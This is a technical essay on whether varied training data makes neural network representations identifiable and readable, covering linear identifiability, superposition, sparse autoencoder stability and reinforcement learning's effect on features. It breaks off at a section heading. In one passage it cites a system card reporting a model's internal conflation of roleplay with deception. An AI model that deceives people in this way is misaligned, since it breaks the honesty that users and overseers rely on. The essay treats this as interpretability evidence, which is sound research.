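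The two models' representations remain quite different despite their almost identical predictions. In model 1, the representations of texts about red and blue things point in opposite directions. Any linear map would keep them opposite, but in model 2 they are at right angles. The best linear map from one model to the other explains only half the variance. A straight line separates the red and green texts from the blue and yellow ones in model 1 but not in model 2, so a linear probe for that grouping would work only in model 1.

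Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have very different representations. Similarly, Nielsen and colleagues found that some networks trained on CIFAR-10 performed about equally well but had substantially dissimilar representations. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which suggests that architecture contributes to the similarity.

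Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that two models' representations must be close to linearly related when the logit distance between the models is small. To compute this distance, they square the differences between the two models' logits, sum over the tokens, average over texts and take the square root. In the four-token example, the distance is about 14 and grows as the output vectors get longer, so it detects the disagreement that the KL divergence misses. The guarantee is stronger when the logits vary substantially in every direction that the representation uses.

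A small KL divergence limits the logit distance only if no probability falls below some minimum τ. The bound is

(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Even at that maximum, the multiplier is about 23 million, so a KL divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that the logit distance is below about 150. Real models give many tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the bound even weaker.

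Varied text might help determine the representation. When a context always has the same continuation, training keeps pushing the other probabilities toward zero, where large changes to the representation hardly affect the loss. Contexts with several plausible continuations keep more probabilities away from zero and so constrain more of the logits. This is a guess, and any benefit would be limited because most tokens are nearly impossible after almost any text.

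There is better evidence that the training objective matters. In experiments on synthetic data and images, the 2026 team trained student networks to imitate a teacher, either by minimizing KL divergence or by matching logits. The students that matched logits had representations closer to the teacher's, and linear probes could recover more of the teacher's concepts from them.

Nelson and colleagues compared the final representations of two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. By the measure they used for ResNet-18, the average error was 0.131 after linear alignment, only slightly lower than the 0.150 after a rotation and rescaling. They describe this as excellent linear alignment, but pairs of masked autoencoders, which the linear theorem does not cover, had errors below 0.05 after linear alignment.

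### Earlier layers

All of this concerns the final representation, whereas interpretability researchers often study earlier layers. Those layers affect the output through further nonlinear steps, and a network could rearrange an early layer and undo the change later. Nelson and colleagues prove that such freedom is limited if the later layers roughly preserve distances. Let *g* now stand for the later layers and *z* for the representation at the earlier one. The requirement is that for any two nearby points,

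‖*z* − *z*′‖/(1 + *L*) ≤ ‖*g*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)‖ ≤ (1 + *L*)‖*z* − *z*′‖

A function with this property is called locally bi-Lipschitz, and here *L* is a number that measures how much the function stretches or shrinks distances. If two models have the same outputs, we can go from the first model's early layer to the output and then back to the second model's early layer. This route changes distances by at most a factor of (1 + *L*)². A map that nearly preserves distances must be close to a rigid motion, that is, a combination of rotation, reflection and shift. The two early layers therefore match up to a rigid motion, with an error of at most

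*c*√(2*L* + *L*²) × Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the representation and *c* depends on the number of dimensions.

The bound is very loose. In three dimensions, *c* is about 18.8, so if later layers distort distances by only 1%, the bound allows an error of 2.7 diameters, which rules out almost nothing. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of the diameter requires distortion under about 0.0014%. Real errors may be much smaller than the bound. In pairs of small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, representations matched more closely when the decoder came closer to preserving distances.

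The other assumptions are also hard to satisfy. The later layers must map different representations to different outputs, and the representations must fill a convex region, one with no holes or dents. A language model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many texts, so its representations form a finite set of points, which cannot fill a region. Nelson and colleagues name the difficulty of testing the bi-Lipschitz assumption as their main limitation.

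Their application of the theorem to language models also has a gap. They treat the final representation as the output, but two models with equal predictions share that representation only up to a linear map, which can greatly stretch distances. If the later layers did nothing, *L* would be zero, and the theorem would imply that final representations match up to a rigid motion. The two models in the first table show that this is false. Using the logits as the output would avoid the problem, but the theorem would then require the whole path from the early layer to the logits to preserve distances.

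### From predictions to human concepts

When the diversity condition holds, the next-token probabilities and the output vectors together determine the final representation. Two texts with the same next-token probabilities therefore have the same final representation, however different their content. A concept can appear in that representation only if it changes those probabilities. To say more about human concepts, we need assumptions about how they influence text.

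Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of discrete concepts *c*, such as topic and sentiment, generates both the text so far, *x*, and the next token, *y*. The concepts can influence one another in any way, but once they are known, *x* gives no further information about *y*. Bayes' rule then gives, for every combination of concept values,

log *p*(*y* | *x*) = log *p*(*c* | *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *c*) − log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*)

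Average this over the combinations that usually go with token *y*, then subtract the same expression for a reference token. The left side becomes a difference between logits. With enough tokens, the diversity condition allows us to solve for the representation, and if the contribution of the last term is negligible, the result is

*f*(*x*) ≈ *A*[log *p*(*c* | *x*)] + *b*

The bracketed term is a list with one entry for each combination of concept values. The final representation would be a linear function of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the concepts after reading the text. This would help explain why the step from "woman" to "man" resembles the step from "queen" to "king", since both change the probability of one concept without changing the others.

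The theorem requires three further conditions for the last term to be negligible. The text and next token together must almost determine the concepts. The tokens used in the proof must be associated with nearly the same distribution of concepts, and log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) must be nearly the same whichever of those tokens comes next.

The final condition, taken literally, defeats the purpose of the theorem. Under the assumed model, replacing one token with another changes log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) by the log-odds of the two tokens given the concepts minus their log-odds given the text. If this difference is close to zero for every combination of concepts, the odds must be nearly the same for all combinations, and therefore in all texts. "King" would be as likely relative to "queen" in a text about a man as in one about a woman. These odds determine the representation, so *f*(*x*) would hardly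 change from one text to another. Liu and colleagues explain the condition as applying to the relevant combinations of concepts, but their formula covers all of them.

Even if the formula held exactly, we could not use it to recover every concept. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, far more than the few thousand dimensions of a typical representation, so the map *A* must discard information. Liu and colleagues derive *A* from what they call the data diversity condition, but this is the same condition on output vectors as before.

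Their experiments are consistent with the general idea but don't test the theorem closely. In simulations with binary concepts, a linear classifier recovered the concepts more accurately when the networks observed more variables, as expected if additional variables help determine the concepts. For real language models, they used 27 pairs that each differed in one binary concept, computed the direction between the two members of each pair, and trained a linear classifier for each concept. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, each classifier aligned with the direction for its own concept and much less with the others.

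This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a classifier trained to separate two groups will usually point from one toward the other, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Liu and colleagues also tested how well individual features from four kinds of sparse autoencoder tracked the same concepts. The average correlations were all below 0.8 (1 would be perfect recovery).

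### Convergence between separately trained models

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that different AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis). Diversity might cause this, because fewer representations work for a model that has to handle more kinds of input and task. Later work has questioned both the measurements and the explanation. Nelson and colleagues point out that existing theory largely doesn't explain convergence across different kinds of model, because each identifiability theorem depends on its own assumptions about the data.

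Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, objects to measuring similarity by distances between activations. An invertible linear map can change which texts are close together while later weights compensate, leaving every prediction the same. Picozzi therefore compares distances between predictions. For two texts with next-token probabilities *p* and *q*, the Fisher–Rao distance is

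2 arccos(Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ))

The distance between two predictions is 0 when they are identical and π when they have no possible token in common. Picozzi calculated these distances for the same set of texts in ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and recurrent networks, then ranked the pairs of texts by distance in each model and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. For distances between activations, it was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last layer. The low last-layer figure is compatible with the GPT-2 result, because that comparison allowed linear maps to be applied to the activations first.

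Some of the agreement in predictions is unsurprising, because models that predict the same text well must make similar predictions, and the distances between those predictions must be similar too. For pairs of models with the same tokenizer (the rule that divides text into tokens), Picozzi calculated that their predictions guaranteed a correlation of at least 0.61 to 0.67, compared with the observed 0.76 to 0.83. But some similarity extends beyond predictions. Comparing last-layer representations from two language models with those of a vision model trained without language gave a rank correlation of 0.39, most of which remained after controlling for how often words occur together in text. This fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, although a single shared representation would give a much higher correlation.

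Picozzi also ran a controlled experiment with eight pairs of artificial languages. The two languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and were equally predictable, but had different rules for which token follows which. Picozzi trained three kinds of network, each at two sizes, on every language. Changing the language changed the distances between predictions almost exactly as expected, while changing the architecture barely changed them. This is strong evidence that the rules of the language determine the geometry of the predictions, but that is close to true by definition for networks that predict accurately, and the experiment doesn't show that their hidden layers were the same.

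None of these studies isolates data diversity as the cause of convergence. The CIFAR-10 experiment changed the number of images, the Pythia comparison used two runs of the same training procedure, and the artificial languages differed in their rules, but neither was designed to be more varied. Picozzi's design could test diversity if the rules and the amount of text stayed fixed while the number of different contexts the networks see changed. If diversity drives convergence, networks trained on more contexts should have hidden layers that match each other more closely than those of networks trained on fewer, even on contexts that both groups predict equally well.

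## From identifiable features to readable ones

Even if varied training text left only one good representation up to a linear map, people might not be able to read it. They would still need to find which directions to inspect, and the features along those directions may not match any human concept. Varied data may also give a layer more features to represent than it has dimensions, in which case the network has to store them in overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition, and it is the main reason to think that diversity could make a network harder to interpret.

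### Layers without natural axes

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that the individual units of some layers have no special status, because later weights can compensate for any invertible mixing of them and keep the network's output the same. This is true of a transformer's residual stream, so there is no reason to expect its individual entries to be readable.

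An activation function such as ReLU removes the freedom because it acts on each unit separately. Features can then line up with units, and in some vision networks many do. But many units, especially in language models, respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues propose superposition as the explanation.

### Five features in two dimensions

Their toy model takes a list *x* of *n* feature values, compresses it to *m* numbers, and tries to recover the list:

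*h* = *Wx* and *y* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Training minimizes the squared difference between *y* and *x*. Each column of *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on sparsity, the share of inputs in which a feature is zero. When the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, in a pentagon.

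We can see why sparsity matters by choosing the weights by hand. Suppose the five directions are 72 degrees apart, each with length 1.203, and every bias is −0.447. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, it also adds 0.447 to each neighboring feature, and the bias cancels this exactly. The output is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, the output is 0 for both of them and 0.447 for feature 2, which was inactive. When each feature is independently active 10% of the time, two or more are active in only 8% of inputs, so such errors are rare. When each is active half the time, two or more are active in 81% of inputs.

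By the same arithmetic, two features that never occur together can share a line without interfering with each other, but features that often occur together need directions that are closer to perpendicular. This requirement is less restrictive in a large layer, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

More varied data could increase superposition by adding features and by making each existing feature appear in a smaller share of examples, which raises sparsity. But it may also cause features that never appeared together to co-occur, which discourages superposition because features that share a line in activation space interfere when both are active. Hilton's CoinRun agent may have avoided superposition because the game has only a few kinds of object and the readable layer had 32 channels.

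This argument applies more to single units than to directions, since a feature in superposition still has its own direction. It is also untested in the form that matters here. Elhage and colleagues set the sparsity themselves, and they caution that it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that weight decay, a training setting, also changes the degree of superposition in a similar toy model when the data is held fixed.

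### How a sparse autoencoder chooses directions

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the overlapping directions without labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list *f* of feature values, and its decoder rebuilds *x* as a sum of dictionary vectors weighted by those values. One standard version minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

where *x̂* is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the penalty for using many features. Another version, TopK, keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero.

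The preference for few features selects the axes. Suppose a network represents only two features, "red" as (1, 0) and "left" as (0, 1). A red shape on the right is then (1, 0), and a blue shape on the left is (0, 1). A dictionary with those two vectors needs only one of them for each image. If we rotate the dictionary by 45 degrees, each image needs both vectors, and the values add up to 1.41 instead of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct the images equally well, but the penalty favors the first. Lachapelle and colleagues used the same idea when they limited how many units each task could use.

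Superposition limits how well this works. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a standard autoencoder generally fails to fully recover the true features unless they are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. In one example, two features point in opposite directions and have the values 1.0 and 0.8. The activations contain only the difference, so the autoencoder returns 0.2 and 0.

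If varied data makes each feature rarer, the network therefore tends to overlap features more, which makes its units harder to read. But this sparsity also makes the features easier for an autoencoder to separate, provided the autoencoder is trained on enough examples of each one.

### Two features that always occur together

A sparsity penalty cannot separate features that always occur together. Suppose every red shape is on the left and every shape on the left is red, so their activation is always (1, 1). The vectors for "red" and "left" rebuild it exactly, with values that add up to 2. A single merged vector, (1, 1)/√2, also rebuilds it exactly, but with a value of 1.41, so the penalty is lower for the merged vector.

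| Images in the data | Vectors for "red" and "left" | With the merged vector |
|---|---|---|
| Red on the left | Exact; total 2 | Merged alone: exact; total 1.41 |
| The same, plus red on the right | Exact; totals 2 and 1 | Merged and "red": exact; totals 1.41 and 1 |
| The same, plus blue on the left | Exact; totals 2, 1 and 1 | Merged and "red": cannot rebuild blue on the left with positive values |

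The data must include both "red" without "left" and "left" without "red", since the second row shows that the first alone is not enough. This is the combination-coverage requirement again, applied to activations instead of images. Even then, a larger dictionary can bring the ambiguity back, because with room for a third vector it could keep "red", "left" and the merged vector, which brings the totals down to 1.41, 1 and 1.

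*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, without further assumptions, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate two features that always occur together. The remedy depends on why they occur together. If the network has separate features that happened to always occur together in the autoencoder's data, running the network on more varied inputs could help. If the network's own training never separated them, it may have only one feature, like an agent that treats the coin and the wall as one thing, and the merged vector would then describe the network correctly.

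### Dictionaries from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of each pair one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, and 42% in Pythia-160M, with 32,000. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

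A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers tested how well the description predicted when the feature was active. Shared features scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well, so the unshared features were not simply noise. One, for common words in legal language such as disclaimers and court documents, scored 0.91 out of 1. Which readable features a dictionary learns can therefore depend on the seed, as one would expect if several dictionaries fit the same activations.

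Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic, reporting an average similarity of 0.80 between matched TopK features in Pythia-160M. This is partly compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result, because many pairs can fall below their threshold even when the average is 0.80. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. However, Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with a penalty on total activation were more stable than TopK ones, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, agree with Paulo and Belrose here.

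In Song's experiment, the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. More varied text could make dictionaries less consistent if it makes each feature rarer while the number of tokens stays fixed.

Song and colleagues also give a theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary, up to the order and scale of its vectors. It requires exact reconstruction, at most *k* active features per input, and data that cover the combinations of features densely enough. For a dictionary of *d* vectors, a sufficient number of examples is

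*k* × (number of ways to choose *k* features from *d*)²

With 16 features and 3 active at a time, the formula requires 940,800 examples. The paper's small synthetic experiment recovered the true features almost perfectly (0.97) with only 50,000, so the requirement is stricter than necessary. With 16,384 features and 40 active at a time, the formula requires more than 10²⁴⁰ examples, so it can't explain why real autoencoders agree as much as they do.

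Agreement between runs does not imply that they found the true features, either. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic data with 100 known features. Ordinary autoencoders had an average similarity of 0.57 to one another but only 0.48 to the true features. Training the features in a fixed order of importance raised the similarity between autoencoders to 0.66 and their similarity to the true features to 0.81. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, however, the method made only the earliest features more consistent and lowered the average consistency.

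### Conditions for a unique dictionary

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), asks for more than a stable dictionary. Two autoencoders should also use the same features on the same input. Their impossibility theorem shows that the first does not guarantee the second. A two-dimensional version has four dictionary vectors:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1), *d*₃ = (0.89, 0.45), *d*₄ = (0.45, 0.89)

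The activation (3, 3) equals 3*d*₁ + 3*d*₂ and also 2.24*d*₃ + 2.24*d*₄. Both descriptions are exact, and each uses two features. Two encoders could share this dictionary and reconstruct every input equally well, but still activate different features for the same input.

The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, not that training tends to find them. In the general construction, all the dictionary vectors lie in a subspace with only *k* dimensions. With *k* = 40, such a dictionary would reconstruct 768-dimensional activations badly unless the activations happened to lie close to a 40-dimensional subspace.

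To rule out this ambiguity, Nelson and colleagues adapt the restricted isometry property from signal processing. In its original form, the property requires

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

for every list *z* with few nonzero values, where *D* is the dictionary and δ is small. In other words, any small group of dictionary vectors must be nearly perpendicular. *d*₁ and *d*₃ fail badly, because their cosine similarity is 0.89 and δ would have to be at least that large. Nobody can check every group in a realistic dictionary, since there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 vectors from 4,096. The approximate version therefore covers only the features that are active in pairs of inputs that actually occur. It can also serve as a training penalty. For two vectors with cosine similarity *c*, the penalty is *c*².

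The theory also requires a richness condition on which features occur together. For every feature, it must be possible to draw two inputs that share only that feature. For every pair of features, it must be possible to draw two inputs that share no features, one containing the first feature of the pair and the other containing the second. If "red" and "left" always occur together, any two inputs that share "red" also share "left", and the condition fails. Zheng and colleagues similarly required measurements to have a single factor in common. Neither condition requires every combination to occur.

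Another condition, sufficient diversity, concerns how strongly features are active. If "red" and "left" always had the same values whenever they occurred together, that group of features would fail this condition. After the paper was accepted, the team formalized the proofs in Lean with the help of an AI model and found that their original condition was too weak. They replaced it with one that requires the values to vary continuously over some region, and the theorem then held.

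Under these conditions, two autoencoders that reconstruct well must have nearly the same dictionaries and use nearly the same features on each input, apart from order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. In tests on Pythia-160M, the error was 15–18% of the activations' squared length, so the guarantee may be loose in practice.

They tested three changes to TopK, adding one at a time. In each cell below, the first number is the average similarity of matched dictionary vectors, and the second is the overlap between the features that two autoencoders use on the same input:

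| Autoencoder | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61; 0.11 | 0.81; 0.40 | 0.84; 0.52 |
| Negative feature values allowed | 0.94; 0.49 | 0.87; 0.63 | 0.86; 0.52 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.93; 0.49 | 0.86; 0.53 | 0.85; 0.59 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00; 1.00 | 0.80; 0.38 | 0.81; 0.36 |

The synthetic result is nearly perfect, but the baseline is weak there because the true features could be negative and TopK's features can't be. On real activations, most of the gain for Pythia came from allowing negative values, which other researchers had already proposed. The isometry penalty, which is closest to the new theory, reduced the overlap for Pythia but raised it for DINOv2. The penalty did improve the dictionaries in one respect, since when a classical search algorithm chose the features for Pythia instead of the encoder, the overlap was higher with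 the penalty (0.47) than without it (0.40). The five-step encoder had the best reconstruction but the lowest agreement, which the researchers attribute mainly to optimization.

Another recent result fits this theory awkwardly. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features in Pythia-70M with many close neighbors in the dictionary were more likely to reappear under other seeds. They had expected isolated features to be the most stable, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions. Ranking features by crowding alone placed a stable feature above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% when ranking by how often a feature was active and 50% by chance.

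A crowded feature might have more chances to find a match, so the team randomly rotated the other dictionary, which preserves crowding but destroys any real correspondence. After the rotation, crowding did not predict matches. True matches were also active on the same tokens, while near neighbors within a dictionary mostly were not. Neighbors that respond to different inputs may not compete to describe the same one, which would explain why crowding does no harm here. However, all the runs received the data in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match.

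### More activations or more varied ones

The amount and variety of data used to train the autoencoder also matter. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with much less data, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features would reappear.

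Even 29% may be too high for independent runs. Of the three matched pairs that the team describes in detail, two have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely if the runs had different starting weights, which suggests that they shared a seed.

They then held the number of activations fixed and compared two ways of choosing them: sampling at random, and repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already chosen to get a more varied set. The varied sets produced features with better automated descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction. This is some of the most direct evidence that variety improves readability when quantity is held constant. However, the experiment varied the autoencoder's training data, not the language model's. The second method also selected unusually large activations, 29% longer than average in the smallest set,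 which may be easier to describe regardless of variety.

### Readable labels and real features

The scores researchers use to judge sparse autoencoders also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a widely used set of tests. Two of them remove selected features and measure the effect on classifiers. When 500 features were removed, both scores fell during training, as though an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Most of the other tests could not reliably rank four similar autoencoders, and the rankings from different tests were almost independent. Scores for automated descriptions were fairly repeatable, but Chanin could not check them against known features because his synthetic features had no meaning to describe.

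More consistent autoencoders have not been clearly better at finding human concepts. Nelson and colleagues measured how well classifiers could recover known concepts from features in Pythia. Accuracy was 90.9% for TopK and between 90.6% and 90.8% for their three alternatives, differences too small to matter. Paulo and Belrose found that stable features within a single dictionary tend to be easier to describe. But this relation can fail across models, as it did for DINOv2 in Colin's study.

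An average over all features can also hide problems with the important ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated more than 600 autoencoders and ranked each one's features by dominance, their average share of the total activation. A language model then read a feature's description and tried to rank three text examples by how strongly they activated the feature. It got the full order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The gap is small, and two of the seven types of autoencoder did not show it. Ideally, though, the dominant features would have the more accurate descriptions, because they account for most of the total activation. Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates in the dictionary.

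Some of these near-duplicates show how a feature can have a good label without matching a human concept. Zhang and Wang describe a dictionary that has no single feature for color, but several for "color in a certain context", all of which add nearly the same vector to the reconstruction. They found a real case in Pythia-160M, where one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The two were rarely active together, but adding either one's vector where neither was active changed the next-token scores in almost the same way. The labels "definite article" and "possessive" correctly describe when each feature is active, but would lead people to expect different effects.

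Other features may match no existing concept. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, which might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has described. With a unique dictionary, researchers would find the same unfamiliar feature in every run, so it would at least be worth trying to work out what it means.

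## What the theory and evidence predict for frontier models

Nearly all the evidence on diversity comes from small networks or small open models. Frontier models are much larger, and their developers train them in two stages with different sources of diversity. One of the newest is Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, describes pretraining on a mix of public web text, other datasets and synthetic text written by other models. Post-training then turned the model into an assistant, in part through reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model attempted tasks in many separate environments, such as math problems or a simulated computer, and a program or another model graded the results.

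No laboratory publishes a measure of how varied either stage is, so the entries below are rough estimates:

| Level of abstraction | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Words and grammar | Very varied | Mostly the formats that the tasks use |
| Things, topics and tone | Very varied | Limited to the chosen subjects |
| Tasks | Many, but only implicit in the text | One to many, depending on the environments |
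| Goals and strategies | Those of many writers and characters | Whatever earns a high grade |

Five predictions follow if the earlier results carry over to models of this size. All five are inferences, because no theorem covers a model trained this way and no experiment has varied the diversity of a frontier model's data while holding the rest of its training fixed.

### What reinforcement learning changes

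Three studies from 2026 examined the second stage in small open models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. The two models share one list of feature values, but each has its own dictionary vector for every feature. The team measured how far a feature belongs to the tuned model by

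‖*d*_tuned‖₁ / (‖*d*_base‖₁ + ‖*d*_tuned‖₁)

where ‖*d*‖₁ is the sum of a vector's absolute entries. The result is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and close to 1 for a feature that only the tuned model uses.

The researchers trained two copies of each base model on the same math dataset, one by reinforcement learning and the other by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions. Fine-tuning added many features that scored above 0.8 and dropped some of the old ones. Reinforcement learning added and dropped few features, although it raised one model, Qwen3-4B, from 26.0% to 77.0% on a standard math test.

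Shi and colleagues also looked for the features behind gains in other subjects. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and kept the features that were more active in the trained model across five tests, which left 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, and forcing them on made the base models answer 13% to 56% correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trained models started with every selected question right and the base models with every one wrong, so any change in correctness would look like an effect of the features. A model that replaces its wrong answer with one of three others at random will be right a third of the time, and the main results don't compare these features with randomly chosen ones.

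Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from a base model and its later checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same direction across checkpoints. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 600 steps of training on math substantially changed only about ten features, and the changes were largest near the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the start of a new step, while those that weakened responded to things and units mentioned in the problem, or to connecting phrases.

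The reward required a correct number in a particular answer format. Adding the strengthened directions to the base model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. But when format was ignored, the base model scored 27.5% and the trained model only 30.8%. Training had mostly taught the model to put answers it could already find in the required format.

The dictionary left about half the variance in the activations unexplained, so it may have missed other changes. Du and colleagues also measured the changes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, which may favor features related to how an answer begins.

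The third study, *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026), traced a 3-billion-parameter model's ability to call outside programs to a compact set of features. Replacing the trained model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised its share of correct tool calls by about 31 percentage points. This is odd, because a reconstruction normally loses information. The same procedure raised the untrained model's share by 6.8 points, with an uncertainty of 5.0.

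### Properties that vary freely in pretraining

The topic, language and tone of internet text vary almost independently. In the grid experiments of Uselis and colleagues, features became additive as the training data covered more combinations of concepts, so these properties should be linearly readable in frontier models. The linear identifiability theorem for next-token prediction suggests that separately trained models should also represent them in the same way up to a linear map. Both predictions are large extrapolations, because the vision networks in the experiments had concept labels, and the theorem covers only final representations and requires the models to make equal predictions.

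A stricter test of this prediction would train a probe for tone on one model, transfer it to another using a linear map fitted on different texts, and check whether it still works. Finding a good probe in each model separately would hardly test the prediction. The prediction would be in doubt if transferred probes failed for properties that vary freely, or worked no better for them than for properties that rarely vary.

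*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) counts representations that recur across models among the regularities a theory should explain, which is mildly encouraging. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November review of mechanistic interpretability, lists instability across random seeds among the failures of sparse autoencoders. This need not contradict the prediction, because Paulo and Belrose found that most features changed with the seed even when both autoencoders were trained on the same model. Instability in an autoencoder's features therefore doesn't imply that the model itself is unstable. Testing the prediction requires comparing two complete training runs of a frontier model, and no laboratory appears to have published such a comparison.

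### Properties that always occur together

If two properties never occur apart in any stage of training, a model should represent them as one feature. This is an inference from the coin and the wall in CoinRun, and from the recurrent networks of Vafidis and colleagues, which separated strongly correlated factors but not perfectly correlated ones. Pretraining should therefore fuse few properties, since very few are perfectly correlated in trillions of words of text. Fusion is more likely for properties that appear mainly in post-training, where the data are more uniform.

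Du's study partially tests this prediction. The reward always tied correct arithmetic to the answer format, yet the model had separate features for the two. Removing one set of features cut accuracy on grade-school math problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. The features probably stayed separate because correct sums and answer formats occur separately in pretraining text, and a later reward that treats them alike need not merge features the model already has. The prediction should therefore apply to the whole training history rather than to a single stage.

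Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports an internal conflation of roleplay with deception, which may be only weak evidence of fusion. Pretraining text should contain each without the other, since people write novels without deceiving anyone and commit fraud without playing a character. If the model had one feature for both, that would count against the first prediction more than it would support this one. The two may instead share a feature for stating things that are not true, which would be broader than either label and would not be a case of fusion.

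Contrasting data should be able to separate factors that a model has fused, which is not always desirable. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean, contrasting examples can help small models isolate an unwanted factor they had not picked up from the original data alone. The study measured behavior, not features, so it only suggests that contrast works this way.

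The clearest evidence against the prediction would be a model with separate directions for two properties that its developers had deliberately never separated in the training data. The directions would have to reappear in several training runs, and editing one would have to leave the other's effects unchanged.

### More text without new combinations

Adding data that repeat known combinations should do little to separate features. This inference again rests on the grid experiments of Uselis and colleagues.

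Collecting more web text also adds combinations. Suppose "melted apple" appears in one sentence per million. A random sample of 100,000 sentences has about a 10% chance of including it, a sample of a million has a 63% chance, and a sample of ten million will almost certainly include it. Training twice on the same ten million sentences adds no new combinations, and neither does paraphrasing them. Synthetic text would add new combinations if the generator were instructed to pair things that rarely appear together, but a generator that rewrites existing pages mostly repeats their combinations.

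The prediction concerns how features are arranged, and a model can keep improving in other ways. In Du's main experiment, about 86% of the feature strengthening happened in the first 50 of 600 steps. But when the team restarted training from the plateau and ran it for another 2,000 steps on the same kind of problem, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The team did not measure whether the extra training also made the features cleaner.

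The amount of text also matters when some parts of the combinations are very rare, as Redhardt and colleagues found. If a series of models had equal coverage and plenty of examples of every part, but their features kept becoming more additive and more consistent as the amount of text grew, that would count against the prediction.

### One environment or many

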